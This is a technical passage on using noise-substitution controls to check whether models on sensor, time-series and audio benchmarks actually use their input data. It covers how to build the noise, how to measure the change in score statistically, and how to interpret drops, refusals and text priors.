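In the main task, a model received three seconds of MEG from around the start of a word and had to pick the matching audio clip from 1,464 candidates, so chance was 0.068%. With real recordings, it picked the right clip 44.4% of the time. The researchers then replaced each test window of MEG with noise, keeping the trained model, candidate clips, sensor positions and listener's identity unchanged. The model scored 0.079% on noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 0.054% on noise matched to each window's own mean and standard deviation.

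Both figures are consistent with guessing. The test had 71,736 windows, so guessing would give about 49 correct answers, give or take about 7, and the two kinds of noise got roughly 57 and 39. The matched noise kept each window's overall level and spread, so those were not enough to find the clip. The listener's identity was also still in the input, which suggests that it wasn't a useful cue either.

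Sentence length nearly became a confound again when the researchers tried to improve the model by pooling its evidence across windows from the same sentence. Long sentences have more candidate clips, so they collected more support. Pooling raised the score from 44.1% to 71.2% without a correction for this, but only to 52.1% with the correction, where noise still scored at chance. A tester who changes how a system combines or scores its inputs should therefore run the noise again.

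For a benchmark of sensor data, the simplest remedy is to cut every series to the same length. If that would remove the relevant event, the tester can instead give each noise series the length of a series from another, randomly chosen item.

### Items about noise

Some questions are about noise, so noise is a valid input for them. *TimeSeriesExam* (Cai, Choudhry and colleagues, 2024) has more than 700 multiple-choice questions built from artificial series, including 87 in a category called noise understanding. One question template is "Is the given time series a white noise process?" White noise has no structure in time, and independent Gaussian draws are a textbook example of it, so the correct answer after substitution is always yes.

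Suppose half of these items originally had the answer yes. A model that reads every series perfectly would fall from 100% to 50%, the same score as guessing on a yes/no question. The tester could not distinguish this model from one that ignores the data.

Other questions in the exam are affected in different ways. With Gaussian draws matched to each series' mean and standard deviation:

| Question | Original answer | Answer after substitution | What to do |
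|---|---|---|---|
| Is this white noise? | Yes | Yes | Exclude |
| Is this white noise? | No | Yes | Give it a new gold answer |
| Is this a random walk? | Yes | No | Give it a new gold answer |
| Which of two series with the same pattern is noisier? | The first | Probably still the first | Exclude, or give both series the same spread |
| Which wave shape does the series follow? | Sine wave | "No Wave", which is one of the options | Give it a new gold answer |
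| How does the sine wave's amplitude change? | It grows | None, as there is no sine wave | Keep the original gold answer |

The question about which series is noisier can still be answered after substitution, which is easy to overlook. Adding noise to a pattern increases its standard deviation, so the noisier series has the larger one, and matched noise preserves that difference.

An item belongs in the "exclude" group if its correct answer stays the same after substitution, because the tester then can't tell from a correct response whether the model relied on the original data. This group includes questions about something the tester deliberately kept, such as the number of readings. If the answer changes to another definite one, the tester should store the new answer alongside the old one to score responses against both.

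After relabelling, the answer to every white-noise item is yes, so a model that always says yes would get them all right. Cai and colleagues link each answer option to a program that generates series for which that option is true. A better solution is to use these programs to give a "yes" item a new series whose answer is no, and vice versa, which keeps the answers balanced. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to real recordings such as electrocardiograms, with question templates written as Python functions that also work out the answer. If a function calculates the answer from the recording's numbers, rerunning it on the substituted numbers gives a new gold answer. This doesn't work if the answer comes from a stored label, such as a doctor's diagnosis.

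Prompts in *TimeSeriesExam* also include a worked example with its own series and answer. The tester should leave that series unchanged. Replacing it would make the example's answer wrong, and the model might do worse just because of that.

### Awkward channels

**Zero variance.** A channel that never changes has a standard deviation of zero, so matched noise would reproduce it exactly. Chen and colleagues use a standard deviation of 1.0 in that case. This is harmless for a motor running at 1,450 revolutions a minute, but it often produces impossible values for a valve position that must lie between 0 and 1. The channel's typical standard deviation in other items is a better choice. If the constant is a setting, such as the configured weight of a load, it may be best to leave it as part of the equipment description. However, if the question is whether a sensor is stuck, the constant value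 is the evidence, so the tester has to replace it.

**Physical limits.** Flow through a one-way valve can't be negative, but Gaussian noise can. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, about 16% of draws fall below zero. Setting these to zero raises the mean to 2.17 and scatters exact zeros through the series, which look like pump stoppages. Redrawing them until they are positive raises the mean to 2.58. Chen and colleagues don't clip their noise, which keeps the statistics right but allows impossible readings. Shuffling avoids the problem, as does drawing from an always-positive distribution, such as the log-normal, with parameters chosen to give the right mean and spread.

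An integer channel may hold counts, measurements or codes, so the tester has to go by what the numbers mean, not how the file stores them. Rounded noise works for counts and for measurements such as motor speed. It doesn't work for codes, because an alarm code of 1.4 means nothing, and rounding it to 1 may produce the code for something unrelated. Shuffling the codes isn't enough if the presence of code 2 reveals the answer, as it does for the pump. In that case, the tester can take the whole column from another item or remove it from both versions.

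When readings are missing, the usual approach is to keep the gaps where they are and calculate the mean and spread from the valid readings only, as *EIDOS* does for the spread. Some files mark a gap with a number such as −999. If one of twenty readings is −999 and the rest are about 28, including it gives a standard deviation of about 224, which makes the noise unrealistic. The tester should move the gaps if they could themselves be a cue, for example when the question is whether a sensor is failing.

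**Correlated channels.** *FactoryBench* includes both the position that the controller commands and the position that the robot reaches, and many faults appear as a difference between the two. Separate noise for each channel would therefore make even a healthy robot look broken. One solution is to shuffle whole rows, so that values recorded together stay together. Another is to draw all the channels at once:

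$$\mathbf{x}'_t = \mathbf{m} + L\,\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t, \qquad LL^{\top} = \Sigma,$$

where **m** holds the channel means, Σ is the matrix of their variances and covariances, and **ε**ₜ is a list of independent standard Gaussian draws. This keeps the correlations between channels and removes the order in time. The common way of computing *L*, called Cholesky decomposition, can fail if a channel is constant or two channels are identical, so the tester should set those aside first. Both methods will also preserve a fault that consists of a steady disagreement between channels. Where one channel follows exactly from others, as electrical power follows from voltage and current, the tester can replace the others and recalculate it.

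### Models that run code

Some systems do not put the series' numbers in the prompt. *TS-Agent* (2025) gives a language model tools for accessing and analysing the series and lets it choose which to use. *Zero-Shot Time-Series Question Answering via Decoupled Perception and Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that first measures properties such as the mean, the trend and the main frequencies, then answers from the stored results. It takes new measurements for each series, as a noise test requires. If a system instead looked up saved results by item number, the model would answer from the real data while the tester believed it had only noise.

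The tester therefore has to replace the file that the code opens and clear anything saved from earlier runs. File names can also give away the answer, as "pump_blocked_filter_017.csv" does. Access to the internet or other folders matters too, because many benchmarks are public and a capable model may find the original item.

Running code also makes noise much easier for a model to recognise. With a single line, the model can calculate the correlation between neighbouring readings, which is close to zero for independent draws and often close to one for a real sensor. A model that notices a near-zero correlation may report faulty data instead of choosing an option. Phase-randomised noise or a series from another item is harder to detect this way.

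When a model has to open the data file with a tool, the tester can check the log of tool calls to see whether it did. There is no such record when the data is in the prompt. If the model never opened the file and had no other access to the readings, its answer can't have depended on them.

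## Measuring the change in score

After running both versions, the tester has two scores for each item, one on the real data and one on the noise. The totals will usually differ a little even if the model ignores the data, because many models answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. The difference also depends on which items are in the benchmark. The tester must check whether the difference is larger than these two kinds of chance would normally produce.

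### The difference for each item

Let $s_i$ be the score on item *i* with real data and $s'_i$ the score with noise. The per-item difference, its mean over *n* items and the standard error of that mean are

$$d_i = s'_i - s_i, \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}{n(n-1)}}.$$

The mean is the change in score. The standard error estimates how much that mean would typically vary from one set of *n* items to another.

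Suppose a model answers 200 four-option items with these results:

| | Right under noise | Wrong under noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on real data | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Wrong on real data | 14 | 66 | 80 |
| Total | 84 | 116 | 200 |

The difference is −1 for 50 items, +1 for 14 and 0 for the other 136, so the mean is (14 − 50)/200 = −0.18, a drop of 18 percentage points. The squared differences add up to 64. Subtracting 200 × 0.18² = 6.48 leaves 57.52, so the standard error is √(57.52/(200 × 199)) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 7.4 points, either side of the mean, from roughly −25 to −11 points. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a drop this large.

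On the chance-corrected scale, the change and its standard error both grow by a third, to −24 and 5.1, so the conclusion is the same. If a benchmark mixes answer formats, the tester should correct each item's score for chance before taking the differences.

A tester who had only the two totals, 60% and 42%, would have to treat them as results from unrelated sets of items, which gives a standard error of √(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.42 × 0.58/200), or 4.9 points. The paired standard error is smaller because items that are easy on real data are often easy under noise too, and subtracting one score from the other removes this shared variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends pairing when comparing two models. The paired formula also works for one model on two versions of the data.

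Pairing matters most when few items change. If the model had lost 10 items and gained 2, the drop would be 4 points, with a paired interval of about −7.4 to −0.6. The unpaired interval would run from about −14 to +6, so the tester would probably miss the drop.

For right/wrong scores, McNemar's test gives a quick check. SAS's *The POWER Procedure* explains that the test is equivalent to testing a single proportion among the items whose scores changed. If noise made no difference on average, about half of the 64 changes would go each way, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 14 would happen about 7 times in a million.

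These intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Miller recommends them, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that they work badly for small benchmarks. In their simulations of a single model's score on 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paired intervals were also too narrow. The clearest failure occurs when no item changes, because the standard error is then zero, which implies a certainty that 30 items can't support. If noise changed the result on 9.5% of items overall, a set of 30 would still show no changes about one time in twenty.

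Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for paired comparisons with few items. A simple version adds one to each of the four counts in the table and draws random sets of proportions from the matching Dirichlet distribution. For the worked example, the interval is about −25 to −10, almost the same as before. The choice of method matters much more with a few dozen items.

### Items that share a recording or template

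The formula above assumes that the 200 items are independent, but they often aren't, because one recording may supply several questions and one template may supply hundreds. If the tester replaces a recording that five questions depend on, the model may well start getting all five wrong, which is less informative than new errors on five unrelated items.

Miller's clustered standard error allows for this:

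$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2},$$

where *c* runs over the groups. It adds up the deviations within each group before squaring, so items that change together increase the total.

If the 200 items come from 40 recordings with five questions each, and the differences within a recording have a correlation of 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2. The standard error then rises by a factor of about 1.5, from 3.8 to 5.6 points, and the interval widens to about −29 to −7. The increase can be much larger; when Miller applied the same adjustment to single-model scores on three existing benchmarks, the standard errors grew by factors of 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05.

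When items share both recordings and templates, the tester needs to account for both groupings in the standard error. If each template appears at most once per recording, a reasonable estimate of the squared standard error is the sum of the squared clustered standard errors for the two groupings, minus the squared ordinary standard error. Clustered standard errors do not work well with very few groups. A benchmark built from six templates has only six template groups, however many items each template produces, so it is better to show the change in score for each template separately.

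### Repeated draws

With several draws of noise per item, the tester averages the scores within each item first:

$$d_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s'_{ik} - \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} s_{ij},$$

where *K* is the number of noise draws and *J* the number of runs on the original item. The earlier formulas then apply unchanged. Treating 200 items with five draws each as 1,000 independent results would make the standard error too small.

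Miller's variance formula shows what the extra runs achieve:

$$\text{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{real}}}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{K}\right).$$

Here ω² is the variance between items in their true change, and the two σ² terms are the average variance between repeated runs of the same item. The σ²_noise term includes both the model's randomness and the random choice of noise. More runs per item reduce the last two terms, but only more items can reduce the effect of ω². In Miller's example of two models on 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

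The spread of the total scores across draws measures how much the result depends on the draw for these particular 200 items. Suppose five draws give totals of 42, 41, 43.5, 42.5 and 41%, with a standard deviation of about one point. That standard deviation is enough as an error bar if only these items matter. A claim about similar items in general must also include the variation between items, which is why the error in the example is closer to four points than one. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same distinction for repeated answers to a set of questions.

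Setting the model's sampling temperature to zero would remove most of its randomness. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce variance, because it can change the model's average score and increase the differences between items.

### Many models and categories

Chen and colleagues tested four systems with the series replaced or altered in six ways, which makes 24 comparisons before any split by question type. If none of the changes had an effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%.

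Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive among the 24 comparisons at 5% or below. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/24, the second with 0.05/23 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The drop in the worked example passes easily. The simplest correction for intervals is to widen all 24 by using 3.08 standard errors instead of 1.96, which turns −25 to −11 into about −30 to −6. If the tester chooses one or two main comparisons before running anything, the correction can be less strict, and the rest can be labelled exploratory.

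Comparing the drops of two models needs a separate test. Suppose model A drops by 18 points with a standard error of 3.8, and model B drops by 8 with a standard error of 4.2. Only A's drop is significant, but that doesn't show that A depends more on the data. The gap between the drops is 10 points, with a standard error of 5.7 if the two results are independent, so it could be due to chance. Since both models answered the same items, it is better to subtract B's difference from A's on each item and analyse the results in the same way.

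### Claiming that nothing changed

A non-significant drop often means only that there were too few items. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) and *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) both warn against reading it as "no effect". No test can show that a change is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is smaller than a margin *m* chosen in advance.

The usual method performs two one-sided tests. One tries to reject a true change of −*m* or below, and the other a true change of +*m* or above. If both succeed at the 5% level, the tester can claim equivalence within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors either way, lies entirely between −*m* and +*m*. Combined with the ordinary test, it gives four possible outcomes, shown here with a 4-point margin. In the last three rows, about 30% of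 items change correctness:

| Items | Change | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −18 | −25 to −11 | −24 to −12 | Changed |
| 200 | −2 | −9.6 to 5.6 | −8.4 to 4.4 | Undecided |
| 1,606 | −0.5 | −3.2 to 2.2 | −2.7 to 1.7 | Equivalent |
| 5,000 | −2 | −3.5 to −0.5 | −3.3 to −0.7 | Changed, but by less than the margin |

The last outcome occurs in practice. *NOLLI* (2026) compares scores on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles, with an equivalence margin of 10 points. All 12 models it tested for equivalence passed, but McNemar tests still detected differences of up to 4.8 points for four of them.

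The number of items needed follows from the share that change correctness, *p*. If the true mean change is zero, the variance of the per-item difference is *p*, because each changed item contributes a squared difference of 1. The standard error is therefore √(*p*/*n*). The test succeeds when the observed change is closer to zero than *m* − 1.645 SE. For 80% power, this has to happen in 80% of repeated tests, leaving 10% for misses on each side, and a normal distribution has 10% of its values more than 1.282 standard errors above its mean. So *m* has to equal (1.645 + 1.282) SE, which gives

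$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\, p}{m^2} = \frac{8.57 \times 0.30}{0.04^2} \approx 1{,}600.$$

With 200 items and the same rate of change, the 90% interval extends 6.4 points either side of the estimate, so it can't fit within a 4-point margin even if the observed change is zero.

Halving the margin from 4 points to 2 raises the number of items needed from about 1,600 to about 6,400. At the 4-point margin, about 540 items are enough if the model's score changes on only 10% of them. If the true change is −1 point, the requirement rises from 1,600 to about 2,100, because the true change is closer to the edge of the margin. The grouping in the earlier example would multiply the 1,600 by 2.2, to about 3,500.

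*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) has tables of required sample sizes for the similar problem of showing that a compressed model performs as well as the original. The tables are useful for seeing how often items change on familiar benchmarks, but the sample-size formula uses 0.842 where the calculation above uses 1.282. Using 0.842 here would give about 1,160 items and an actual power of about 60%. Singh's sample sizes need to be about 39% larger to reach the stated 80% power.

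Choosing the margin is partly a matter of judgement, so the tester should explain the choice. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale because this is about a fifth of a standard deviation of the scores and is below the usual level of disagreement between annotators. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis use the smallest effect they have enough data to test. With 200 items and 30% of them changing, that would be about 11 points, which is probably too large for most noise checks.

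For noise substitution, the margin should also be small compared with the model's lead over chance. The model in the worked example scored 60% where chance is 25%, so a margin of 4 points is about a ninth of its lead. A model that scored 30% could lose 4 of its 5 points above chance and still be within the same margin.

The average score can stay almost the same even when many answers change. Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models medical exam questions with and without their images in *JMed48k*. Removing the images lowered Hulu-Med 4B's accuracy by only 0.3 points, but 8.3% of items went from right to wrong and 8.0% went from wrong to right. Testers should report both counts alongside the net change. Running the original items twice shows how many answers change when the input stays the same.

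### Refusals and unreadable answers

Besides counting refusals and unreadable answers as wrong, the tester should report two figures for each version: validity, the share of items with a usable answer, and accuracy. Here is how the worked example might look if 30 of the 116 wrong results under noise were refusals:

| | Real data | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 200 of 200 | 170 of 200 |
| Correct, as a share of all items | 60% | 42% |
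| Correct, as a share of valid answers | 60% | 49% |

Suppose the model had answered 22 of those 30 items correctly on the real data. Then 11 of the 18 points lost come from refusals and 7 from valid answers. If the tester drops the 30 items from both versions, the change is −14 items in 170, or −8.2 points. If each refusal instead counts as a quarter of a correct answer, the average for a guess, the change is about −14 points. All three figures describe the same outputs, so the tester has to choose the main one beforehand.

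This happened on a larger scale when Xun and colleagues removed the images. GPT-5 mini declined 20.3% of the questions, often explaining that the figure was missing. Its score fell by 23.1 points with refusals counted as wrong, 12.2 with those items excluded, and 18.1 with refusals scored at 24.5%, the model's accuracy when told to guess. Random guessing would score about 20%, so the model had little ability to answer the refused questions without the images.

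Some researchers exclude invalid outputs. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) does so partly on the grounds that most parsing failures reflect real problems with the model, such as contradictory answers or endless repetition. That seems a better reason to count them as wrong. The choice hardly matters when the failure rate is 1.3%, as in that paper's manual check. It matters much more in a noise check, where the rate can change sharply between versions and the excluded items may be those most affected by the missing data.

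Counting invalid outputs as wrong makes the score depend on both answering correctly and following the required format. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), a test of document classification, one model gave 9 unreadable replies to 38,377 documents and another gave 2,771. The researchers therefore repeated their comparisons using only documents with readable replies to all three prompts. The second model's accuracy rose by about three points, but the ranking of the prompts didn't change. A noise check can include the same secondary analysis, using only items with valid answers in both versions.

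The tester should count refusals and malformed answers separately, as *JudgeSense* (2026) does. *JudgeSense* also counts the pairs where a model refused exactly one of two versions. In a noise check, a refusal that appears only after substitution may mean that the model detected something wrong with the data. A malformed answer may be a parser problem. Singh found that a strict parser rejected 617 of 1,000 answers to maths problems, in many cases because the model had put a dollar sign before the number. A more flexible parser raised the measured accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same output. Reading a sample of the rejected answers from both versions will usually reveal this kind of mistake. The tester should rerun any request that fails because of a server error or timeout.

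## What a drop in score shows

A reliable drop shows that the model's responses depend on the data. The model, its settings, the question and the options are the same in both runs, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the data.

A drop in score alone is weak evidence that the wording of the questions reveals little about the answers, that the real data helped the model, or that the model interpreted the data correctly. Researchers often draw these conclusions anyway. The clearest examples come from benchmarks of questions about audio, where researchers have run noise substitution alongside other controls.

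*MMAU* (Sakshi, Tyagi et al., 2024) reports an early test of this kind. The benchmark has 10,000 multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds, and the researchers replaced the test clips with Gaussian noise. The scores of GAMA, Qwen2-Audio-Instruct and Gemini Pro 1.5 fell substantially, while those of MuLLaMa and SALMONN hardly changed. The researchers concluded that the first three models depended more on the audio, and the result supports little beyond that.

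### The wording can still matter

The size of a drop says little about question priors. A better guide is how far above chance the score remains under noise, as a share of how far above chance it was originally:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{s' - E}{s - E},$$

where s is the score on real data, s′ the score on noise and E the chance level. The share is 0 if the model falls to guessing and 1 if the noise makes no difference.

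Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues (2025), in *MMAU-Pro*, replaced the audio in a harder successor to *MMAU* with Gaussian noise. The benchmark has 5,305 questions, and they put chance at 23.4%. The last column is calculated from their scores:

| Model | Real audio (%) | Noise (%) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 51.7 | 47.2 | 84% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 38.7 | 34.9 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 46.1 | 31.3 | 35% |
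| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 52.2 | 30.6 | 25% |

They inferred that the questions contain "minimal exploitable language cues", because noise would have had little effect if such cues were enough. But the drops only show that the cues weren't enough to answer all the questions. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 24 points above chance on clips that contained only noise, so it must have been getting many answers from something other than the clips.

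The exact shares depend on the chance level. With the 25.9% that Foo and colleagues use for the multiple-choice questions, Audio Flamingo 3 keeps 83% and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B keeps 18%. The overall scores also include 625 open-ended questions, graded by another language model, that have no obvious chance level. These make up only 12% of the benchmark, too few to explain most of what Audio Flamingo 3 keeps.

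Foo and colleagues measured the effect of wording more directly by removing the audio. They tested eight models on three benchmarks, including *MMAU-Pro* and another set of audio questions, MMAR. Their *text-prior rate* is accuracy without audio divided by accuracy with it. On average, the models kept 60% to 72% of their accuracy without the audio.

That sounds like more than it is, because the rate counts lucky guesses. A model that scores 50% with audio and guesses without it would have a text-prior rate of 50% on four-option questions, even if the wording gave away nothing. Subtracting chance gives lower figures:

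| Benchmark | With audio (%) | Without audio (%) | Text-prior rate | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6 | 44.6 | 65% | 45% |
| MMAR | 56.5 | 34.2 | 61% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0 | 36.0 | 72% | 42% |

The correction also changes the order of the benchmarks. *MMAU-Pro* has the highest text-prior rate partly because the models did worst on it with audio, so guessing makes up more of the score. Even so, 42% seems too high for a benchmark with minimal language cues.

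The drop also varies widely between types of question. On the *MMAU-Pro* questions about speech, the eight models averaged 57.6% with audio and 33.0% without. On the 1,047 questions about environmental sounds, they averaged 44.5% with audio and 41.6% without. A tester who reported only the overall drop would miss that the audio made almost no difference on this large group of questions.

For individual models, the two experiments don't always agree. Without audio, Audio Flamingo 3 kept 68% of its above-chance score, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B kept 42% and Phi-4-Multimodal kept only 15%, far below the 75% it kept on noise. Differences in scoring may explain some of this disagreement. Kumar and colleagues used a separate model to find the option closest in meaning to each response, so even a complaint about static would count as choosing an option. Foo and colleagues extracted the option the model had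 chosen and left out the open-ended questions. The two sets of figures are therefore only roughly comparable.

### Which text-only model to use

Kumar and colleagues also gave the questions and options, without audio, to five ordinary language models. These models scored between 16% and 33% on *MMAU-Pro*, compared with 28% to 41% on three earlier benchmarks. The researchers took this as further evidence that language priors can't solve their benchmark.

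The lowest score, 16.3%, came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Guessing would have scored about 23%, so the result can't be explained only by the model finding no cues. The model may have refused some questions or answered in a form that the scorer mishandled. When Foo and colleagues ran the same model on the multiple-choice questions, it scored 31.2%.

Audio Flamingo 3 is built on this language model, yet it scored 44.1% without audio. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which has the same base, scored 39.3%. Foo and colleagues found this pattern in most of their models and suggest that training on audio strengthens the text prior. A likely reason is that an audio model has seen many questions about recordings and learned which answers tend to be correct.

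A low score from a text-only model shows only that this model failed to exploit the wording. A tester can measure how much a particular audio model depends on the wording by testing that same model without the audio. To estimate how much of the benchmark can be answered from the wording alone, the tester should try several models and focus on the highest score. The highest score among the ordinary language models that Foo and colleagues tested was 41.0%, from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct.

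In *MMAU-Pro*, Kumar and colleagues had language models rephrase the questions, and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's score rose from 43.4% to 48.6% with the same audio. They concluded that the new wording carried stronger cues, though it may also have been easier to understand. They also gave 177 questions either three or ten options. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 51.4% with three options and 37.8% with ten, which they took as evidence that more options force models to rely on the audio. But the score expected from guessing also fell, from 33.3% to 10%. Corrected for guessing, the model's score rose from 27% to 31%, so the drop is not evidence that it relied more on the audio.

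### When the score falls to chance

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *MDAR*, using questions about clips from Chinese films. They replaced the clips with white noise of the same length and tested four systems, including GPT-4o Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. All four fell close to the guessing rate of 24.8%. With real audio, GPT-4o Audio had scored 68.5% and the larger version of Qwen2.5-Omni had scored 76.7%.

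The way the questions were made may explain part of the difference. A language model was told to write questions that nobody could answer from the text alone, and human experts then removed or corrected the bad ones. The researchers say the systems still got some answers from the wording.

A score near chance under noise is much better evidence of weak priors than a large drop is, but it isn't conclusive. Suppose a model can answer half of the questions correctly from their wording alone, but refuses half of them when the audio is replaced with static. If refusals count as wrong, it will score 25%, the same as guessing among four options. The tester can rule this out by counting refusals and running the model with no audio.

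### Noise can do harm of its own

It seems natural to read a drop as the amount by which the real data helped. But the comparison is between real data and noise, not between real data and nothing. With a third run in which the data are absent, the tester can split the drop into two parts:

$$s_{\text{real}} - s_{\text{noise}} = (s_{\text{real}} - s_{\text{none}}) + (s_{\text{none}} - s_{\text{noise}}).$$

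Part of the drop in score comes from losing what the data add. The rest comes from the noise itself, which can make the model do worse than it would with no data at all.

Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, showed that noise itself can disrupt a model and lower its score. They gave audio-language models text questions that need no audio, such as school science and maths problems, and added five seconds of quiet Gaussian noise. The noise couldn't remove any useful information, so any loss had to come from disruption. The losses were mostly modest. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B fell by 0.7 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and Phi-4-Multimodal fell by 4.4 points, from 78.8% to 74.4%.

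More answers changed than these averages suggest. For Phi-4-Multimodal, noise changed whether the answer was right on about one in six science questions. Louder and longer noise disrupted its answers more. Taking a majority vote over eight answers raised the model's scores, but it still scored lower with noise (77.4%) than without it (83.7%). A tester therefore can't rely on repeated runs to remove the effect of noise.

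Phi-4-Multimodal lost only 3.8 points when Kumar and colleagues replaced the *MMAU-Pro* audio with noise. The tasks are too different to subtract one figure from the other, but disruption from the noise could plausibly account for the whole drop.

### Three runs on animal sounds

Plachouras, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *BEANS-Next and ROOTS*, provide all three runs on the same questions. Their benchmark, BEANS-Next, tests models on recordings of animals. As a control, they replaced the recordings with Gaussian noise of the same duration. They also removed the audio altogether, in one case telling the model that it was unavailable and that it should make its best guess. These are some of the results for Audio Flamingo Next:

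| Task | Real audio | Noise | No audio, model told | Drop under noise | Part due to losing the audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a bird present? | 88.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| Which description fits the sound? | 50.1 | 25.6 | 43.2 | 24.5 | 6.9 |
| How clear is the signal? | 33.9 | 30.4 | 32.5 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Which call types are present? | 44.1 | 20.4 | 46.4 | 23.7 | −2.3 |

The model scores 50% on the yes/no bird question with either control, so its entire advantage over guessing comes from the recordings.

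On the description question, the model's score fell 24.5 points when noise replaced the audio, but only 6.9 points when the researchers removed the audio. More than two-thirds of the drop with noise came from the noise making the model do worse than it did with no audio. The model still scored 40.2% when the researchers removed the audio without telling it, so the instruction to guess wasn't the main reason for this difference.

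The call-type figures are F1 scores, which penalise both missing and wrong labels. Audio Flamingo Next scored much higher with the real recordings than with noise, but slightly higher still with no audio. Plachouras and colleagues found that one text-only model got the same 46.4 by listing all five call types every time, although that list was never exactly right for any recording. A tester who had only the first two columns would probably conclude that Audio Flamingo Next was good at recognising calls.

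Noise can also raise a score. On a multiple-choice question about how many vocalisations a recording contains, Audio Flamingo Next scored 26.0% on real audio, 47.8% on noise and 15.4% when given no audio and told it was missing. The model may have responded to noise by repeatedly choosing one option that was often correct. The same response pattern would have lowered the score if that option had usually been wrong. A similar problem arises with machine data when the noise looks like a fault.

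Chen and colleagues found a related pattern outside audio: some time-series systems lost points under noise but not when the researchers removed the series.

### Missing answers

The score from a no-data run can also depend on whether the model is told that the data is missing. Plachouras and colleagues gave three ordinary language models only the text of their questions. On multiple-choice questions about acoustic properties, all three gave a valid answer more than 99% of the time when told that the audio was unavailable, but only 1.3% to 5.8% of the time when not told. On the description question, Qwen2.5 7B scored 29.6% when told and 0.1% when not told, although the question wording was equally informative in both cases.

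If the tester used the 0.1%, the real audio would seem to supply nearly all of an audio model's score. But valid answers alone aren't enough. When not told that the audio was missing, two of the text-only models answered "yes" to all 2,000 questions about whether a bird was present. All the answers were valid and half were correct, but they were useless for detecting birds.

Averages that leave out invalid answers can be just as misleading. When the task was to estimate the pitch of a call from a species excluded from training, Audio Flamingo Next had an average error of 249 hertz on real audio, but it gave a number for only 1.8% of the recordings. NatureLM-audio gave a number every time, and its average error rose from 208 hertz on real audio to 418 on noise, so its estimates depended on the recordings. They were still worse than those of Qwen2.5 7B, a text-only model, which had an average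 error of 79 hertz when told that there was no audio, perhaps because it gave a typical pitch.

Plachouras and colleagues recommend considering a model's score alongside the share of valid answers and the score from always giving the same answer.

### Unfamiliar input

Noise can also lower a score because it is unlike anything the model has seen, which can happen when a tester shuffles one column of a table. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, the first version of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) explain how this can make an irrelevant column look important.

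One demonstration of the problem uses two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that have a correlation of 0.9. The outcome is x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ has no effect on it. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, is trained on 200 examples. High values of x₁ almost always come with high values of x₂, so the forest learns little about other combinations. Shuffling x₂ creates many of those combinations. For these, some trees use training examples with a similar x₁ and others use ones with a similar x₂. The predictions get worse, so x₂ looks important even though it doesn't affect the outcome.

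Part of a drop in score may come from the strangeness of the input, because impossible sensor readings may themselves cause errors. However, a large language model has probably seen plenty of random numbers, so they may not be strange to it, and nobody can easily check which combinations of prompt and data were in its training.

Hooker and Mentch suggest either generating new values that are consistent with the other inputs or retraining the model without the useful information. In their simulations, these approaches agreed on which inputs mattered most. Retraining is rarely practical for a large language model and would produce a different model from the one under test, so the remaining option is to generate replacement values that are consistent with the other inputs.

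Borgonovo and colleagues describe one way to make them for a single variable in a table:

1. Convert every variable to a standard bell-shaped scale, using the rank of each value.
2. Predict the chosen variable from the others.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors between rows and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

In an example with two variables whose correlation is 0.95, ordinary shuffling creates points far from any real data. Shuffling the errors without the change of scale is better but still puts some points outside the possible range. The full method keeps the new points among the old ones. The new data provably follow the same distribution as the original if a *Gaussian copula* describes the relationships between the variables, meaning that the variables behave like correlated Gaussian variables once they are on the bell-shaped scale.

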